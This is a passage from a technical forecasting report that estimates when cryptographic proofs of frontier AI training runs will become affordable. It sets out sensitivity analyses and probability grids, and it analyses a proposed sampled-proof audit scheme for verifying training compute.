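The date when a proof would cost no more than the training it covers, early 2035, depends mostly on how fast the overhead falls and much less on its size today. A tenfold error in today's overhead moves the date by 2.3 years, while algorithmic progress that stays at the low estimate delays it to the end of 2053. Under some assumptions there is no such date, and we put a 40% weight on that outcome even for runs in arithmetic that a prover can follow exactly.

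These differences come from the shape of the waiting-time formula. Without the floor it is

t = (log10 ω0 − log10 β) / log10 g

Multiplying ω0 by ten or dividing β by ten adds 1 to the numerator, which lengthens the wait by 1/log10 g years. That increase depends only on g.

| g per year | Years per order of magnitude in ω0 or β | Years from an overhead of 2,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 18.7 |
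| 2 | 3.3 | 11.0 |
| 2.7 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The date is most sensitive to g when g is small. Raising g from 1.5 to 1.6 makes the date 2.6 years earlier, but raising it from 3 to 3.1 makes it less than three months earlier. A forecaster who expects slow progress therefore has to estimate the rate much more carefully than one who expects fast progress.

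### One input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values, with β = 1 and a floor of 0.4 unless the row lists different values. The first rows cover the inputs that can leave the forecast with no date.

| Input | Values | Date | Years moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of arithmetic | fixed point; exact floating point | early 2035; never | no limit |
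| Affordability limit β | 10; 0.1 | spring 2032; never | no limit |
| Context length, through the floor | nearby tokens only (0.4); 8,192 tokens (1.0) | early 2035; never | no limit |
| Algorithms and software, a | 6; 1.5 | autumn 2031; end of 2053 | 22 |
| Today's overhead, ω0 | 200; 20,000 | autumn 2032; mid-2037 | 4.6 |
| Relative hardware gain, r | 1.2; 0.75 | spring 2033; end of 2036 | 3.7 |
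| Growth of frontier runs | any | early 2035 | 0 |

The 22-year range for a is somewhat exaggerated, because existing techniques should be enough to reduce the overhead to about 30. If the overhead falls at the central rate until it reaches 30 and at the slow rate after that, the date is early 2044. The range is then still more than 12 years, nearly three times the range for ω0.

The date depends much less on these assumptions for a buyer willing to pay ten times the cost of training. On the same slow path, the overhead falls to 10 by the end of 2034, less than three years after the central date, and a floor of 0.4 or 1.0 has almost no effect on the date.

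*Bits Under ZK-LLM* compares floating-point and integer arithmetic directly, and its gap is smaller than the factor of millions behind the table. For a single token in one block of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, proving the matrix products in floating point would take an estimated 33.9 hours, against a measured 95 seconds for quantized integers. The ratio is about 1,300, equivalent to 7.2 years at the central rate. But one token is the most favorable case for floating point, because the layer then multiplies a matrix by a single vector and sumcheck saves little work. The gap is wider in training, where thousands of tokens share each matrix.

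Context length also affects the measurement of ω0, in the opposite direction from its effect on the floor. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, a step took 38 seconds with 64 tokens (0.59 seconds per token) and 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens (0.12 seconds per token). Estimating ω0 from the shorter input would make it 4.8 times too high and the date 1.6 years too late.

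### When the date never comes

A floor at or above β rules out a date, but a floor slightly below β delays it surprisingly little. With β = 1, raising the floor from 0.4 to 0.8 adds only about a year. The date is late 2036 with a floor of 0.9 and spring 2039 with a floor of 0.99. Each tenfold reduction in the gap between the floor and β adds 2.3 years. A forecaster therefore needs only a good idea of whether the floor is below β.

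Growth in frontier spending has the same kind of threshold for an agency with a fixed $1 billion to prove whichever run is largest. If spending on that run stays flat at $950 million, the agency can pay for a proof in early 2035. Growth of 5% a year delays this to late 2035, and 8% delays it to early 2037. At 9% the agency can never pay for a proof, because by the time the overhead is near its floor, a proof at 0.4 times the cost of the run exceeds the budget. Training costs have been more than doubling every year, so the agency could prove the largest run only if that growth almost stopped now.

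If the proof must reproduce floating-point arithmetic bit for bit, the forecast is also "never", unless someone finds an algebraic shortcut for matrix products. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list whether one exists among their open problems. A proof that no better method exists would make the "never" permanent. A shortcut as good as the one for integers would remove three to four orders of magnitude. If it also removed the floor, the date would fall between 2041 and 2043, still several years later than for fixed point.

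### Errors that move the date

Some mistakes shift a forecast by as much as a real disagreement about the inputs would. Most of them are easy to detect.

If the limit is a share of the training budget, the right rate is a × r, or 2.7 with central values. Using a × h counts hardware progress twice, giving a rate of 3.6 and a date in spring 2033, almost two years too early. The mistake is easy to make because new chips do make provers faster. A forecast contains this error if chips make proofs cheaper every year while the training run stays at today's price. Multiplying a trend in published overhead factors by a hardware gain is the same mistake.

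The figure of 500,000 came from confusing the proving time for one token with the time for a whole pass. For a pass over 2,048 tokens, this mistake can move the date by up to 7.7 years. Dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens is a quick way to catch it. For models with billions of parameters, the results in the earlier comparison lie between about 0.4 and 110 picoseconds, but reading zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time for one token gives 62,000 picoseconds.

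A measured slowdown that rises while the proving time per token falls is a reason to distrust the baseline. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA's slowdown rises from 5,000 to 11,100 as the input grows from 64 to 2,048 tokens, although the proving time per token falls. Counting operations instead gives a slowdown that falls from about 2,600 to 550. The reported plain step takes only three times as long for 32 times as many tokens, so most of its time on short inputs can't be spent on arithmetic.

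Overheads measured on toy models can make the forecast date too early or too late. A millionfold overhead, typical of small models on short inputs, would put the date in 2041. The 92- to 143-fold slowdowns that Xia and colleagues measured on VeriDP's tiny networks would put it in 2032. One test is to double the batch. If either the proving time or the time without proving hardly changes, the measurement mostly reflects work that doesn't grow with the batch.

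It is harder to rule out that the central forecast may treat a one-off gain as a yearly rate. The overhead fell by a factor of 17 in the 2.6 years between zkLLM and FlashProve, partly because of the switch to narrower numbers. If that switch alone gave a factor of eight, everything else contributed a factor of 2.1, or 1.34 per year. Training provers can still make the same switch once, which would bring ω0 from 2,000 to 250. If the overhead then fell by a factor of 1.34 per year, it would reach 1 in 2047. The factor of eight is a guess based on the width of the numbers, since nobody has measured how much of the gain came from the switch. But the published trend is compatible with a date twelve years later than the central one.

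### How similar forecasts have turned out

Nobody has a track record of forecasting proof costs, so the width of the range has to come from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the cost histories of 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene, and repeatedly pretended to stand at some past date. From there they extended the recent trend and compared it with what happened. Their approximate rule for the variance of the error in the logarithm of the cost is

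K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the typical size of a year's deviation from that trend. The τ term comes from accumulated random shocks, and the τ²/m term, which grows faster with τ, comes from not knowing the true rate.

Large-model provers have less than three years of history, so m = 3 overstates the record. For a forecast eight years ahead, the shocks contribute 8 and the uncertain rate contributes 21. This agrees with the ranking of inputs, in which the rate matters most. A twenty-year record would reduce the rate's contribution from 21 to about 3.

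Farmer and Lafond also found that K tends to be larger for technologies that improve faster. Extending their fitted curves to a cost that falls 2.7-fold per year gives a K of 0.5 to 0.8, though even DNA sequencing, their fastest case, improved only 2.3-fold per year. With these values, one standard deviation after eight years is a factor of about 15 to 65 in the overhead, which moves the date by three to four years. This spread is probably too narrow. The full formula includes a correction for short records, (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is infinite at m = 3. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose.

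Switching to another method of extrapolation would be a weak check. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared trends over time with trends over cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both methods missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

A closer precedent is a cryptographic puzzle that Ron Rivest of MIT published in 1999, which required about 80 trillion squarings, one after another. A programmer solved it in 2019, 15 years earlier than MIT scientists had expected, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*. He needed three and a half years on an ordinary desktop processor. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* describes a rival team that was about to finish after two months, using a new squaring algorithm on a programmable chip. Rivest said that hardware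 and software had both advanced beyond his prediction. The rival team's method was about 21 times faster than the desktop. A one-off gain of that size in proving would bring the 2035 date forward by three years.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of them against what happened. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had reached 94%. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

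Forecasts for a single year look better, though even one year is difficult. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, but forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, by 20 percentage points. The annual State of AI Report, which grades its own twelve-month predictions, has recorded 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018.

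Todd attributes his own misses to not knowing, in early 2025, whether a recent acceleration would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. A forecaster of proof overhead faces the same choice between *zkLLMPoT*'s 1.2-fold yearly gain and the threefold gain of the fastest systems. Todd's experience is a reason not to average them automatically. It is less relevant to reducing the overhead from 30 to 1, where memory traffic becomes the obstacle.

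For these reasons, the range should be wide, with substantial probability on early dates. The central date should move little, because the AI record concerns what models can do, which only indirectly affects how much computation a proof takes.

### A grid of dates

The grid combines three values of ω0 with three of g, for β = 1 and a floor of 0.4. The slow g of 1.6 is the average rate on the path that falls quickly to 30 and slowly afterwards. The fast g of 5.4 is the rate if the high value of a lasts until the overhead reaches 1. We set the weights by judgment, slightly favouring low values of ω0 because of the recent inference provers and slow values of g because of the possible one-off gain.

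| | g = 1.6 (weight 30%) | g = 2.7 (weight 50%) | g = 5.4 (weight 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω0 = 200 (weight 30%) | 2039 | 2032 | 2030 |
| ω0 = 2,000 (weight 50%) | 2044 | 2035 | 2031 |
| ω0 = 20,000 (weight 20%) | 2049 | 2037 | 2033 |

If such a proof ever becomes possible, the middle two thirds of the probability falls between 2031 and 2044, from about three years before the central date to nine years after it. The early side matches Farmer and Lafond's rule. The late side is longer because slow progress delays the date by more years than fast progress brings it forward.

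The 40% weight on no date is the chance that the floor is 1 or higher. Models in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens make a low floor plausible, but getting close to it still requires new algorithms.

We don't multiply all these weights together because the inputs aren't independent. For example, a protocol that avoided committing to attention scores would both lower the floor and make overhead fall faster. We therefore put the chance of no date at 60% in the slow column, 40% in the central one and 10% in the fast one, which still averages 40%. We also move the weight of the corner with ω0 = 200 and g = 5.4 to the central column, because both values depend on inference techniques transferring easily to training, and combining them would count the same improvement twice.

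| Overhead reaches 1 by the end of | Inputs independent | Inputs linked |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4% | 0% |
| 2033 | 21% | 27% |
| 2035 | 36% | 42% |
| 2040 | 47% | 52% |
| 2050 | 60% | 60% |
| Never | 40% | 40% |

The linked column is the better forecast, but its zero for 2030 isn't literal, because a grid of nine cells leaves out unlikely outcomes. The weights on g affect the forecast more than the links do. A reader impressed by Todd's scoring might move 15 percentage points from the slow column to the fast one, which would raise the chance of a proof by the end of 2035 from 42% to about 55% and lower the chance that it never happens to about 33%.

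Every entry in the grid also assumes that developers train in arithmetic that a prover can handle. If there is a 50% chance that they ever do so at frontier scale, independent of the other inputs, the probability of an affordable full proof by the end of 2035 falls to 21%, and the probability assigned to "no date" rises to 70%.

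## Comparing the result with published forecasts

The only published date for proofs of frontier training is mid-2029, almost six years before this report's central estimate for an affordable full proof. That forecast is for proofs of random samples, so it could be right even if a full proof takes until 2035 or never becomes affordable. Other authors say proofs of training are too expensive but don't say when that might change.

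### Judgments without a date

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) looked for ways to enforce rules on large training runs. He ruled out cryptographic proofs because they were very inefficient and could not yet scale to the most advanced models. That judgment was right for 2023, but it isn't a forecast. He proposed instead that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights, and that inspectors check the developer's records by rerunning parts of the training on a small cluster that both sides trust.

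Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, using the mistaken overhead of 500,000. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, gives a more optimistic forecast, that verifying AI development in data centers could be possible within a few years. However, its scheme relies on special verification hardware and a data center that both sides have checked, so its forecast doesn't apply to cryptographic proofs. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, also favor hardware, because they find cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Hardware may not be quicker, though, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years.

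*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposes devices that record the data passing between AI servers. The verifier receives only hashes of these records, and can later have random parts of the computation rerun in a sealed facility. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace the rerunning "if and when they mature". Cankaya wants a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors and takes weeks or months to deploy, which no current prover for training can offer. He also doubts that knowing a model's total training compute would be enough for a treaty between rivals, since it reveals little about how they use the model.

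AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A, recommends that the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as too computationally demanding at present. In an online discussion in summer 2026, one of the people behind the plan partly reconsidered this view. If proving a computation takes a million times as much computing power as running it, a data center that spends 0.1% of its computing power on proofs can still prove one output token in a billion. A developer who faked many billions of tokens would probably be caught. But specialists had pointed out that proving one token might also require proving all the text before it, which could multiply the computing power needed by another ten thousand. Committing to the intermediate values for the earlier text might avoid this increase.

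That argument is about inference, where expectations have risen fastest. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers in May, describes real-time proofs of frontier inference as increasingly plausible in the coming years. It lists evidence about training, such as the compute used, as a direction for future research. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference, because it runs for a long time and each step depends on the one before.

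### How the 2029 proposal works

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, they expect it to add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. Their proposal covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the training procedure. The developer puts the dataset and weights into Merkle trees by hashing every entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The developer can later show that an entry is in a tree by revealing one neighboring hash per level, or 30 hashes for a billion entries. An auditor then picks some training examples at random, and the developer proves a first training step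 on them.

During training, the GPUs compute the roots of six arrays per layer at every step, and the developer publishes them in a chain of hashes. A dishonest developer could invent a consistent record of a computation that never happened, so a device on the cables between servers also hashes the traffic, and the two records have to match. This device can't record traffic between GPUs within a server.

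The auditor commits to a random seed before the run and reveals it only after the developer can no longer change the record. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries to check. For each check, the developer reruns the computation from saved weights and proves that the sampled entries are correct and match the published roots. The proof covers the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, at about 90 constraints per multiply-accumulate.

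### Where 4,605 comes from

As with sampled steps, if 1% of the entries in an array are wrong, k random picks all miss them with probability 0.99^k. To bring this down to 10^-20, the auditor needs

k = ln(10^20) / −ln(0.99) = 46.05 / 0.01005 ≈ 4,583

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the approximation 46.05/0.01, which gives 4,605 and is slightly stricter.

The size of the array doesn't affect the chance of catching errors in a given fraction of its entries. One layer's attention queries for 2,048 tokens form an array of 33.6 million entries, of which the check covers about 4,600, or one in 7,300. If 0.1% of the entries were wrong, the check would miss the problem about 1% of the time. It would almost always miss a single wrong entry.

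The figure of 10^-20 applies to one array that the auditor chooses to check. For the whole run, the greater danger is that the auditor checks none of the false steps. If 1% of steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000 steps, the chance of missing all the false ones is 0.99^1,000, or 4.3×10^-5.

### What $326,000 buys

For a training budget of $100 million, the paper suggests this mix of checks:

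| What one check covers | Number of checks | Cost per check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| One whole step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| All checks | 10,610 | | $326,000 |

These prices assume $2 per GPU-hour. At October's price of $2.74, the total would be about $447,000.

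This mix of ten whole-step checks and 10,000 cheap checks is much weaker than 1,000 whole-step checks. If a developer falsified just one of the roughly 2,600 products involving weights in a step, and did so in 1% of steps, we calculate that the mix would miss it about 83% of the time. If the developer falsified every product in those steps, the cheap checks would almost certainly catch it. Checking 500 to 1,000 whole steps would cost $7 million to $14 million, according to the paper.

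Even those figures are for "steps" of 2,048 tokens, while a real batch may contain 15 million. This matters most for the gradients, because the gradient of each weight is a sum over every token in the batch. Checking 4,605 gradient entries for each of the model's 882 large weight matrices would take

882 × 4,605 × 15,000,000 × 90 ≈ 5.5×10^15 constraints

or about 200 times the published figure for a whole step. Ten such checks would cost nearly $30 million. The auditor could instead check a small group of tokens from each batch, but each check would then cover only one part in 7,300 of the step. A specialized prover could make all of these checks much cheaper.

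Checking only a declared limit on training compute takes less work, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate $15,000 to $25,000. A larger model than declared would have weight arrays of the wrong shape, and extra steps would produce extra network traffic. If the developer secretly trained on α times as much data as declared, only 1/α of the data would be in the committed dataset. The chance that Q random checks expose this is

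1 − α^(−Q)

For twice the declared data, seven checks are enough for a 99% chance of detection.

However, the paper's security argument for this audit doesn't cover where the initial weights came from, so a developer could pass off secretly trained weights as the starting point. Shavit had already suggested requiring initial weights to be generated with a known random-number generator and a short seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan an upgrade to fix this, but they still have to specify details such as the generator and the exact rounding rules. Until they do, the audit can't reliably enforce a compute threshold.

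### Why both forecasts can be right

At the speed the paper assumes, $326,000 pays for about 6×10^14 constraints. A full floating-point proof of the run would need about 1.7×10^27 constraints, roughly three trillion times as many. Sampled proofs could therefore work in 2029 while full proofs of the same arithmetic remain unaffordable.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the estimate by Baker and colleagues. The reduction comes from proving much less of the run. It doesn't show that proving an operation now takes less computation, so a forecaster shouldn't count it when estimating how much provers improve each year.

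For the same reason, a successful demonstration in 2029 would be only weak evidence that a full proof will come earlier. It could delay one, because regulators satisfied with samples would have less reason to fund anything stronger. Cheaper proving would do little to bring the 2029 date forward, because the challenges are already a small part of the expected cost.

### Is 36 months realistic?

The paper lists thirteen open problems but doesn't divide the 36 months into stages. Three of the problems concern the proofs, and two concern repeatable computation on GPUs. Another four involve evidence from the hardware, including a network device that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second. The remaining four are support for mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centers, and a tool that converts ordinary training code into the format the prover needs.

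The developer doesn't need all of these for a first demonstration on a dense model in one data center. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues identify three as critical. The riskiest is still the missing proof of backpropagation in floating point.

For their first target, the million-parameter transformer, the proof has to reproduce the GPU's gradients exactly. A complete proof for a text of 128 tokens would take about 3.5×10^10 constraints, or roughly ten hours on one GPU at the assumed speed, so the computation required is no reason to delay this test. The test would show whether the circuits work, although a frontier model would be hundreds of thousands of times larger.

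Matching the network traffic to the training record is another critical problem. Nvidia's communication software can arrange the same data differently depending on its settings, and much of the traffic consists of partial sums. Someone has to maintain a modified version of the software, add a layer that puts the data into a standard form, or persuade Nvidia to support a fixed format. The third problem is developing a faster repeatable method for the backward pass of attention. This looks like the easiest of the three to solve, since DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reportedly already use repeatable training in production, and Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at 5%.

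Six of the 36 months have passed. The November survey by Xia and colleagues still lists no proof of a pretraining step for a large language model, and it treats committing first and proving samples later as a medium-term research problem. It is still unclear how low the overhead of the commitments can get, what the developer should store, and how many samples are enough.

Work on inference provers, approximate sumcheck and outcome proofs has moved faster since June, but none of it supplies the missing proof of backpropagation.

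The project also seems small for its schedule. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a funding page for one of the paper's three authors, asks for about $8,000 a month for four to twelve months. The grant would support theoretical work, while a separate team builds prototypes. The applicant thinks the most likely failure is that any protocol efficient enough to use will be vulnerable to attack.

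We think there is about a 50% chance that a sampled proof will exist by mid-2029 for a dense pretraining run with at least a billion parameters, because AI can write much of the code and the computing costs are modest. About 15% seems reasonable for a system that a regulator could rely on to check a frontier run against a determined cheat, because that also requires trusted network devices and protection against the attacks described above.

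### From affordable to usable

A fast proof system can still accept false statements because its programmers left out a constraint. Suppose the prover has to halve 7 and round down. It supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit should check both that 7 = 2q + r and that r is 0 or 1. The correct answer is q = 3 and r = 1. Without the check on r, a dishonest prover can also use q = 1 and r = 5, or any other quotient with a matching remainder.

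Every honest proof would still pass, so ordinary testing might never reveal the mistake. Such gaps occur in practice; the public zkLLM code, for example, accepts altered weights. Auditors therefore have to try to construct false proofs, or prove mathematically that the constraints allow only correct results. The 2029 proposal has eight specialized circuits to audit, and the floating-point ones may need different versions for different types of GPU.

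Sometimes the circuit is correct but the statement it proves is too weak. Xia and colleagues describe how a provider can choose weights that make a nominally large model behave like a much smaller one. The proof shows that the provider ran the declared architecture, but a customer who paid for a large model would still be cheated.

For mixture-of-experts models, the developer also has to record which experts each token was routed to and prove that those experts had the highest scores, with a fixed rule for ties. The routing also changes the network traffic, which makes the traffic harder to match to the record.

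In reinforcement learning, the developer has to commit to the random seeds used to generate the model's answers and prove how it calculated the rewards. If another trained model assigns the rewards, that model needs its own proof of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with math and coding tasks, where a fixed program can check the answer.

Regulators also need a procedure for failed proofs, since a hardware error can look like cheating. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation. But if cheaters can easily blame technical faults, the checks no longer deter them. He proposes testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on how to investigate them.

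Developers can do much of the engineering and auditing for full proofs while costs are still falling, but few companies will pay to build and audit a complete prover years before anyone can afford to use it. A delay of one to three years after the cost becomes acceptable seems reasonable, which would move the central date for a usable full proof from early 2035 to between 2036 and 2038. For sampled proofs, engineering and auditing already account for most of the wait.
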